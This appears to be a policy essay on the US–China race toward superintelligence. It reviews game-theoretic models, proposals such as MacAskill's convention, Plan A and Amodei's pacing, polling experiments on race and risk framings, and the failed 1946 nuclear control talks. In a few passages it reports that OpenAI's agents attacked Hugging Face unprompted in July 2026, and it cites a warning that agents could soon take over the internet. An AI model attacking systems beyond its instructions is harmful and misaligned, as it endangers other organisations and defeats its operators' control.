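Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As Roussel and colleagues describe it, competitors in that model choose how much safety to give up, and knowing too much about one another's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. In the 2016 model, losing control is no worse than losing to a rival. Trust and Subversion appear in the newer model because a state can consider catastrophe worse than defeat, and because it must either race or pause rather than adjust its safety gradually.

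*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, RAND, 2026) presents a model that covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. The model includes what states earn from AI before anyone reaches AGI, and their beliefs about AGI's costs and when it will arrive. Those earnings matter because they may give a state good reason to invest even if it never expects to win, and its rival may find it hard to tell whether it is racing to win. A warning that AGI is close directly changes states' beliefs about when it will arrive.

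Roussel and colleagues cite both models to support the point that competitors are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close. A report that China is only a few months behind may be accurate, but it also describes a close race, in which restraint is hardest.

A higher W makes states more likely to race in Roussel and colleagues' model, but higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share in Stafford and Trager's. The results differ because the states in Roussel and colleagues' model have nothing to trade.

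The model's assumptions about a pause are also generous. In it, pausing removes all the danger, and one of the states still gets a safe superintelligence afterwards. If researchers couldn't make superintelligence safe during the pause, the states would have to choose between waiting indefinitely and taking the risk anyway. The model also leaves out the difficulty of checking whether a rival has paused.

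In the model, each state decides only once, as if it were a single person, and both have the same estimate of C. Real presidents face elections, and their views on AI risk differ. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, a state would pause only until a little more safety was worth less than getting ahead. They also expect that more competitors would make a pause harder, and that some states might prefer to keep developing AI with more attention to safety. The model also leaves out the possibility that a state that lost would carry on and build a dangerous superintelligence of its own.

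The exact thresholds therefore mean little, and a minister couldn't put a reliable number on C anyway. It is more useful to know that fear of catastrophe encourages restraint, while belief in a winner's advantage weakens it. Several writers have recently tried to convince governments of the risk of catastrophe without strengthening their belief in that advantage.

### A convention at the start of the explosion

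In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a note published by Forethought in January 2026, William MacAskill proposes that governments decide in advance what will count as the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts would make the final decision on whether it had begun, using benchmarks of AI ability, investment figures and economic data. Once they declared that it had, the United States would begin a promised one-month pause in frontier AI development and hold a convention.

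Delegates would draft treaties on problems that might otherwise arise at nearly the same time, including limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, and how to protect democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police. The treaties would also cover resources that new technology might suddenly make valuable, such as sunlight in space and deuterium in the oceans, which could fuel fusion reactors. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier projects and didn't steal AI models.

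MacAskill wants the plan's threshold to come late enough that politicians can see an intelligence explosion approaching and can use AI to help them deliberate, but early enough that AI isn't yet likely to take over and no country is far more powerful than the rest. Other countries could then still threaten to withhold essential equipment, steal the leading country's algorithms or even use nuclear weapons, so the leading country would have reason to listen to them.

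A threshold also lets someone convey urgency without naming a year. An official who thinks an intelligence explosion is decades away, or impossible, loses little by agreeing to what should happen if one begins. MacAskill thinks turning a gradual acceleration into a definite event would make it easier for politicians to act and for the public to rally. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that AI might pass the benchmarks when no explosion was under way, or that governments might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect the dangers of gradual progress.

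The plan doesn't deny that there is a prize. MacAskill considers the objection that the United States, as the frontrunner, could "get all the power by charging ahead". He replies that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal from American projects, cut off their supplies or attack them. He also expects national leaders to feel uneasy about an intelligence explosion that might undermine their own position, and he doesn't think they care only about their country's narrow interests.

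His most reassuring argument for Washington is that it would give up very little, because he expects its lead to be longer than a month. But Asia Society estimates that the best American models are only two or three months ahead of the best Chinese ones, which is too small a lead to support that argument. A rival that secretly worked through the month would make its AI about 10 per cent more efficient at Aschenbrenner's ordinary pace, but about 2.6 times as efficient at the pace of the intelligence explosion he describes.

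MacAskill thinks the convention would be most useful if the takeoff lasted months or a few years, which he considers most likely. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, it might be nearly over by the time delegates arrived. For that case, he suggests that governments could agree beforehand to start the pause as soon as the panel announced its decision.

China would have more reason to hesitate. MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say, for the sake of political feasibility. He compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the Americans largely wrote. He accepts that the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. He replies that it might honor them anyway, or that delegates could agree to develop AI jointly from then on. Without an agreement of that kind, the convention would do little to lower W for China, even if it gave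 everyone time to think.

### A deal to give up the race

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes a year-by-year path that its authors recommend but don't predict. In the scenario, the United States and China stop an intelligence explosion that would have produced superintelligence in 2030, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explained the plan in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Under the plan, governments would buy time by banning runaway explosions, and companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models. AI would spread widely, so that other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapsed, governments would be able to undo some of what they had built under it.

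Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how two governments that don't trust each other could make this work. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of the chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

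Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would still train new models, but only up to a capability limit that both countries would raise together. Everyone in the world could use the results. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment.

This does more to remove the prize than MacAskill's convention, because neither country can get ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, W would be close to 0 for as long as the limit held. China has an obvious reason to accept, since it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position, but an American president would be giving up a lead. Kokotajlo answers that developers are much worse at controlling AI than the military is at controlling nuclear weapons, and that a president could use superintelligence, unlike a nuclear arsenal,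 against opponents at home.

Plan A also promises extraordinary wealth. Even with the slowdown, the world economy roughly doubles every year in the 2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work, while the government pays everyone a dividend. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI could create a surplus big enough to satisfy everyone, and that people who want faster growth would get more of it than they now expect. This describes an enormous prize that a country doesn't have to win, and it conveys the speed of the coming change better than a call for caution would.

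The growth could start another race. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's after ten years. In the scenario, the two governments therefore have to limit economic growth as well as AI. They confine the fastest growth to jointly monitored special zones and stop any country's economy from more than doubling in a year. They have to keep negotiating to keep the winner's advantage low.

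If the deal fell apart, the resumed race could be worse than the original. Companies would have kept building data centres during the deal, so Kokotajlo thinks countries might resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the added danger depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little danger. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, a failed deal could cause an otherwise avoidable disaster.

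Openness could make a collapse more dangerous too. Each country would know the other's methods and neither would be far ahead, and in both *Racing to the Precipice* and Roussel and colleagues' model, closely matched competitors are the most tempted to cut corners. The project's remedy is to destroy the data centres built since the deal if either side breaks it. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this a version of MAIM. The threat gives each government a reason not to cheat, but it has to be credible in a crisis, when each side would most want to keep its data centres.

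Kokotajlo puts the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent, and thinks the plan would still carry about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the project had neglected the politics. In the reader's view, politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects and would see the point of the deal only if they already believed in a race to superintelligence, in which case they might prefer to take over the AI companies.

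Plan A has a serious weakness as a warning to governments. The scenario's president seeks a deal after a series of alarming advances shows that the government can't control AI while the race continues. A real president who learned about the race from the same advances could decide to try to win it. The plan is also hard to summarise. Zvi quotes an Axios reporter who condensed it to "slow everything down", which leaves out the rapid growth that was supposed to make slowing down attractive.

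### Slowing down without giving up the lead

AI companies have begun to make this case too. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI. He also thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet.

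In 2023, Amodei saw little point in slowing down because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of more powerful ones. Researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that outside evaluators first work inside AI companies with almost the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments. Coordination with authoritarian governments would follow as far as possible, though the steps could overlap.

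This is an urgent warning with a specific request, but it still presents the lead in AI as a prize. Amodei says pacing would give companies time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he rejects stopping development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while still restricting its access to chips. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, an earlier statement from Anthropic, similarly says democracies must lead and shouldn't squander their advantage by helping China catch up.

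The November essay proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to develop its successors. This targets the intelligence explosion directly by interrupting the loop in which each model helps build the next. Nobody would have to guess when an explosion will begin, and users could benefit from the new model during the wait.

The delay might be short. Lifland (2026), a colleague of Kokotajlo's, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that such a rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period, which he thinks would postpone the automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. He expects another measure, a six-week delay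 to one large training run, to postpone it by only two or three days because the company's other research would continue.

Lifland's larger objection is that making superintelligence safe would take many years, and that the United States' lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. The negotiations might lead to Plan A or to the worldwide halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

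If China refused and was determined to race, though, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree about how much safety a lead can buy and how hard to try for a deal, but neither would let China reach superintelligence first. Like Aschenbrenner, both treat the lead as time for safety work, which gives a government reason to slow down when it is ahead and to hurry when it isn't.

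An American might be reassured by a promise that the United States won't lose its lead by pacing, but the same promise gives Beijing reason to doubt that restraint will be mutual. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard with a 12 per cent chance of winning an even-handed contest will join a pause once C is above 2.19 if W is 0.7. If it comes to believe from the leader's language that coming second means losing everything, it won't join until C is above 3.56.

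## What the framings do to public opinion

A model can show what a government should do once a warning has changed its beliefs, but not whether the warning will change them. Researchers have tested that mostly on ordinary citizens. As voters, they can make it easier or harder for a politician to promise victory, though they don't decide when to pause an AI programme.

### The most direct test

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested three messages about an AI arms race on 2,000 American adults, whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed in June 2018. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. About a quarter of the sample, the control group, read nothing more. Everyone else also read one of these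 messages:

- **Nationalist:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a US security official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risk:** To stay ahead, the two countries may rush out military AI that they don't fully understand or can't control, which could cause a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk calls competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
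- **Common humanity:** The same warning, word for word, but with Stephen Hawking in place of Musk. Hawking says AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that good management could make it benefit the world.

People then rated two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it meant giving up some American advantages.

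| What people read | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist message | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War-risk message | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common-humanity message | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Zhang and Dafoe found that only the war-risk message had an effect, and that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. However, the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points. The 27 per cent appears to be the fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to about 0.45 if "don't know" answers count as average, as they did in the analysis.

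The percentage change in an average score depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers had been scored from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5 per cent. Zhang and Dafoe write in their summary that the message "slightly decreases" support, which is a better description.

Even that small effect may have been luck, since the common-humanity message contained the same warning and had no effect. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, so even if none of the messages had any effect, at least one comparison would look statistically significant about a quarter of the time. Or perhaps Musk's mention of a world war made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out the warning.

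The failure of the nationalist message is only partly reassuring, because the control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment tested the effect of more talk of a race on people who had already heard some, so its results don't establish how the idea affects someone who meets it for the first time.

Some readers had been seeing AI described as a competition for years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for this description in more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles that used it grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most used the idea to explain events, though a growing share used it to call for action or criticised it. The Americans who most often used it to call for action came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense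 Department. Two of the three publications are for specialists, so the count better reflects what officials were reading than what the public heard.

### Wanting to compete and cooperate

Many people in the 2018 survey didn't see cooperation and more military investment as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe's chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Center for the Governance of AI), reports that 29 per cent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view of one policy barely predicted their view of the other. The Center's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.12 among people who had read the war-risk message, which is still weak but suggests that a few of them had begun to see a conflict.

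Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people who warn about an arms race have to explain the trade-off between the policies. They suggest testing newspaper articles or videos that say investment in military AI will make cooperation with China less likely. The two statements already named a drawback of each policy, a worse arms race in one case and lost advantages in the other. About half the public accepted each drawback, but nobody had told them that choosing one policy might rule out the other.

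So a politician who promises to stay ahead of China and to work with it on safety offers what many Americans say they want. Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development without giving up the American lead has the same appeal. If Zhang and Dafoe are right, a warning about racing will change little until people hear why they may not be able to have both the lead and cooperation.

### What later experiments changed

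Longer messages can have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for health care, jobs, public safety and education. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The article on risks lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits raised it by 0.24. In an earlier experiment with one-sentence messages, 59 per cent supported developing AI after a positive sentence, 55 per cent after a negative one and 58 per cent after neither.

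The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation, by 0.21 points, but the article on benefits didn't lower it. This is mildly encouraging for proposals such as Plan A, which try to make restraint attractive by promising great wealth, because it suggests that people can hear good news about AI and still want the government to control it. But the article on benefits described gains for everyone and didn't mention a rival that might get them first.

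The design may have exaggerated the effects. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip, so they were partly comparing careful readers with everyone. People also answered straight after reading one side of the argument, when in ordinary life they would hear the other side too. The experiment can't show whether they still held the same opinions a month later.

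Mentioning a rival can change survey answers a good deal. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports on a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults that spring. When Gallup asked about developing AI weapons, 39 per cent were in favour and 48 per cent against. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was building them. America's New Majority Project, which runs political polls, asked voters about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 per cent, though half still preferred limits. This poll had no control group, so some people may have changed their answer because they took the second question as a hint that they should.

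These changes are much larger than any Zhang and Dafoe found, perhaps because the 2018 control group already had a rival in mind. A question about a rival that has a weapon is also easier to answer than one about an arms race in general. Someone who dislikes AI weapons can still think it worse for only the other side to have them, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and a single clause in a poll question can prompt that reasoning.

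Researchers have also tested warnings about extinction, though not mainly to see whether they make people less eager to race. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. That may be good advice for starting a campaign, but voters won't learn what happens if two superpowers race to build superintelligence from a message about a chatbot's effect on a teenager.

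Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that extinction warnings do not draw attention away from the harm AI does now, contrary to a common complaint. According to DIZH, a digital research programme run by Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and concern about present problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. People who stress shared risk can therefore talk about loss of control without making the public forget about discrimination or disinformation. This finding does not show whether they also make the public less keen to beat China.

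Two online experiments, with 39 and 40 American participants, tried to increase support for international cooperation on advanced AI. Neither found a significant effect, but with so few people they would probably have detected only a very large one.

### Polls that seem to disagree

For *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven per cent chose 10, and 72 per cent chose at least 6. The answers were almost the same when RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader.

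RAND concludes that the public agrees with the White House that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. The survey questions don't quite support this. They didn't mention a race or what the country might have to give up to lead, and respondents didn't have to rank AI against other priorities. Most people would probably say yes if asked whether their country should lead in something important.

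Pew asked a similar question but offered answers in words, and the results sound less enthusiastic. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults that June, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 per cent said somewhat important, and 22 per cent said not too important or not important at all. In both surveys, about three-quarters of people thought American leadership at least fairly important. Among Pew's respondents, 54 per cent of Republicans thought it extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to say so as people under 30.

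Pew also asked which country was ahead. Thirty-six per cent said China and 12 per cent said the United States, although the best American models are still slightly ahead of the best Chinese ones. Americans already leaned this way in 2018, when 52 per cent rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world and 46 per cent said the same of America's. Many voters may therefore hear a promise not to lose the lead as a promise to catch up. Zhang and Dafoe warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions between the two countries, and suggested testing how people respond to accurate information about those abilities.

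Other pollsters have asked people to choose between stricter AI rules and staying ahead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April and found that a majority preferred stricter rules even if they might hand the lead to China. In the company's March 2025 survey, most voters wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive, but most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Swartz doesn't give the size of the majority or the exact question. The wording matters because people may accept a chance of losing the lead more readily than a certain loss.

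These answers are compatible because the polls asked different questions. RAND and Pew asked whether leadership is good. Change Research asked whether it is worth looser rules for AI companies, which many voters distrust anyway. Gallup asked about an armed rival, and people became less willing to hold back. The same person can want companies to be careful, want America to be ahead, and want it to have AI weapons if China does.

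People can also support both an agreement with China and restrictions on it. In two AI Policy Institute polls from late 2023, cited by Corvino and Li (2024) in *Survey*, 59 per cent of American voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 71 per cent of American adults disapproved of selling powerful chips to China.

"Leadership" may also mean access to AI's opportunities rather than dominance. In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important, but they weren't more worried about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans care about leadership because they want the opportunities that AI offers, which a country can pursue carefully. Politicians who want a race to superintelligence can easily cite the public's support for leading in AI, but that support is weaker evidence that the public wants such a race than it seems.

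### Opinion in China and elsewhere

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. The proposals differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature added to a proposal's chances of being chosen.

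People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, and the other two features made only about a quarter as much difference. People in five of the countries preferred international rules. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. International rules therefore appeal least to the public in the two countries whose agreement matters most. The Chinese preference for safety was also too small to be statistically significant.

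People supported international rules more when the proposals were about warfare than when they were about the workplace or policing. That fits the idea that people want to work with other countries on dangers that cross borders. People who thought AI risky also preferred safety more strongly. But Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposals, not what people heard about AI, so they can't tell whether a warning about shared risk would lead someone to support safety.

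In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, where many of China's future leaders study. About 61 per cent disagreed with the statement that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26 per cent agreed. Yet 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 17 per cent were worried that it could eventually threaten the human race. Forty-three per cent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 35 per cent supported it.

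The students seem to want cooperation but don't seem to think AI is dangerous enough to stop. They might welcome the small steps that Xiao Qian proposes but reject Plan A. Much may have changed since the survey, which took place two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Corvino and Li also advise caution about the answers on cooperation, because the Chinese government says it wants cooperation. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat account details to be paid. Students at the two best universities in Beijing also don't represent the whole country. Zhang and Dafoe said in 2019 that they planned to survey Chinese people about cooperation with the United States. An experiment on how Chinese people react to hearing that America is racing would be at least as useful.

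### Leaders and a fast takeoff

The people who decide whether to race may not think like the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that "elite" respondents, who had high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs, favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents. Most of them don't work in government, but senior officials tend to come from the same group. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023, but local officials don't negotiate with China. A president also has intelligence briefings, advisers who disagree and a rival who responds to each decision. Surveys can't reproduce those conditions, so what governments have done is better evidence about leaders.

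There is also very little evidence about warnings of a fast takeoff. In the closest experiment, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read the earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation. But they didn't expect job losses much sooner, and they weren't noticeably more likely to support retraining or a universal basic income.

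One possible reason is that many people already expected AI to advance quickly. In 2018, the typical respondent in Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave a 54 per cent chance that machines would, within ten years, do almost all economically important tasks better than the typical human. AI researchers at the time expected this to take much longer. In a more recent poll, Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49 per cent expected expert-level AI within two years. If people already think this and carry on as before, another prediction of an early date is unlikely to alarm them.

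But a date is only part of a warning about an intelligence explosion. Menon and Zhang's experiment, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), was about jobs. It doesn't show whether someone who hears the whole warning will want to race or to pause.

No published experiment seems to compare these framings directly, though one wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give three groups the same account of a fast takeoff, then tell one that the winner would dominate the world, tell another that the builders might lose control, and add nothing for the third. A control group would read nothing about AI or China. Everyone would then say whether they wanted to race, cooperate or pause, and answer again a month later. If the effects were as small as the one Zhang and Dafoe found, each group would need about 700 people for an 80% chance of detecting them.

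## What governments have done with these framings, in 1946 and since 2023

Governments received a similar warning about the atomic bomb in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, when a group of American scientists published *One World or None*, a short book of essays. Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer wrote for it. Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan. The scientists argued that other countries would soon have bombs too, that no defence would work, and that nations would have to control the weapon together or be destroyed by it. The book sold about 100,000 copies.

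Scholars call an appeal like this "macrosecuritization" because it presents humanity, rather than one nation, as needing protection. The political scientist Nathan Sears counted the attempt to control atomic energy among the appeals that failed. That attempt is a useful precedent for AI because the country that was ahead conditionally offered to give up its lead.

### A plan to take the dangerous work away from nations

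Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, led a committee on what Washington should propose to the United Nations. Five consultants advised it, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company. Oppenheimer, one of the five, did the most to shape their thinking. The Acheson–Lilienthal report came out on 28 March 1946.

The consultants began with the fact that a country that makes fuel for power stations has already done much of the work of making a bomb. If every country ran its own plants and promised not to build weapons, inspectors would have to watch thousands of people and guess at their intentions, and each government would suspect the others of cheating. They concluded that a treaty relying on inspection alone would break down.

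The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and own every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Countries and companies could still do work that didn't lead directly to a bomb, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. This would have made the inspectors' job much easier, because they wouldn't have had to find out why a government was running an enrichment plant. Running one at all would have broken the rules.

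The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could get far ahead by seizing the ones on its own territory. A seizure would also be an unmistakable signal. The consultants set out no punishments, but they thought other countries would have roughly a year to respond before the offender had a useful number of bombs.

The plan was too optimistic about how clearly safe nuclear work could be separated from dangerous work. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could turn it into a bomb without another large, conspicuous plant, but physicists soon doubted that this would work as well as the report implied.

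### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch opened his speech on 14 June 1946 by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*).

Baruch kept the international authority but no longer insisted that it own the mines. His most important addition was swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the rules, which permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. Acheson thought this would achieve nothing except a Soviet refusal. Punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would mean war with it, and changing the voting rules wouldn't make that easier.

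Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the system of control was working. The original report was vaguer about the timing, but it too would have let the United States keep its bombs during the transition.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. Every country would sign a ban on making, keeping or using atomic weapons, and those that had bombs would destroy them within three months. Each government would police its own citizens, and the Security Council veto would stay.

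The Soviet Union had good reasons to object to Baruch's plan. It would have to open its mines and factories to foreigners and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. The authority would answer to a United Nations in which most members were friendly to the United States, and without the veto, that majority could approve a war. The United States had an equally good objection to Gromyko's plan, which offered no way to catch a government that signed the ban and built bombs in secret. A government that had destroyed its own bombs would be defenceless against one that cheated.

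Neither side behaved as if it expected an agreement. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, before anyone had proposed international control, and his spies had supplied him with American designs. In July 1946, soon after the talks began, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. In August, Congress made it illegal to share nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

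### Why the warning was not enough

Sears blames failures like this one on governments putting the nation before humanity. Baruch's speech appealed to both, perhaps sincerely. He told the delegates that they were choosing between life and death for everybody, then presented terms that protected the American lead until the end. The prospect of common ruin gave each government a reason to want control, but also a reason to fear being the one without a bomb if control failed.

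Matthew Rendall, who co-wrote the "triple risk" paper on AI races, offers a further reason in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He thinks relying on nuclear weapons is likely to lead to catastrophe in the long run, but governments saw a benefit in them because they seemed to make war less frequent. If he is right, a government could believe the scientists and still keep the bomb if it cared more about the next few years than about the distant future. Once a country had built its alliances and war plans around the weapon, giving it up became much harder.

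Lewis-Jones thinks the solution is to reorder the international system, with the great powers returning to "common security". That may be correct, but control of the weapon would then depend on trust between the powers, which control was meant to create.

The 1946 talks might have failed whatever the wording or terms. Stalin wanted a bomb and had little reason to believe American promises. In that case, their failure is better evidence about Soviet–American relations than about the framing. One case can't settle this, since nobody can rerun the talks with the Acheson–Lilienthal report as written.

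### What is different about AI

In 1946 the United States already had the atomic bomb. No country has yet built a superintelligence, so an agreement made now wouldn't require anyone to give one up, which ought to make agreement easier. But Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, and nothing equivalent has happened with AI.

Accidents aside, an atomic bomb harms nobody until someone decides to use it, so a government could tell itself that its own bombs were safe and only the enemy's were dangerous. This is harder to say about AI systems after OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. The argument that the owner is also in danger was fairly abstract in 1946 but is much more direct for AI.

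The consultants' remedy would be harder to apply to AI. The American government owned its atomic plants, so it could offer to transfer them, but the leading AI systems belong to companies with shareholders and paying customers. The same model that repairs a hospital's software can also help to design its own successor, so there is no equivalent of letting everyone have the isotopes while an authority keeps the plutonium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because so few factories make them, which is why Plan A, the proposal for a joint slowdown, starts with them. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, whereas new ideas don't make a ton of uranium yield ten times as much explosive each year.

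The warning time might also be shorter. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan gave other countries about a year to respond to a seizure. In many forecasts, an intelligence explosion would be over by then.

### From common risk to a race

The official statement on AI that comes closest to *One World or None* is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed it at a meeting Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and mentioned problems of keeping AI in line with human intent. It called for cooperation because many of the risks were international by nature, but it did not commit any signatory to limits on development.

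Presidents Biden and Xi met in California two weeks later and agreed that their experts should talk. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes the resulting meeting on AI risk and safety, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as candid and constructive. That November, the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the outcomes of this round modest.

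The American government's language then changed under a new administration. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. China signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain declined to. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits.

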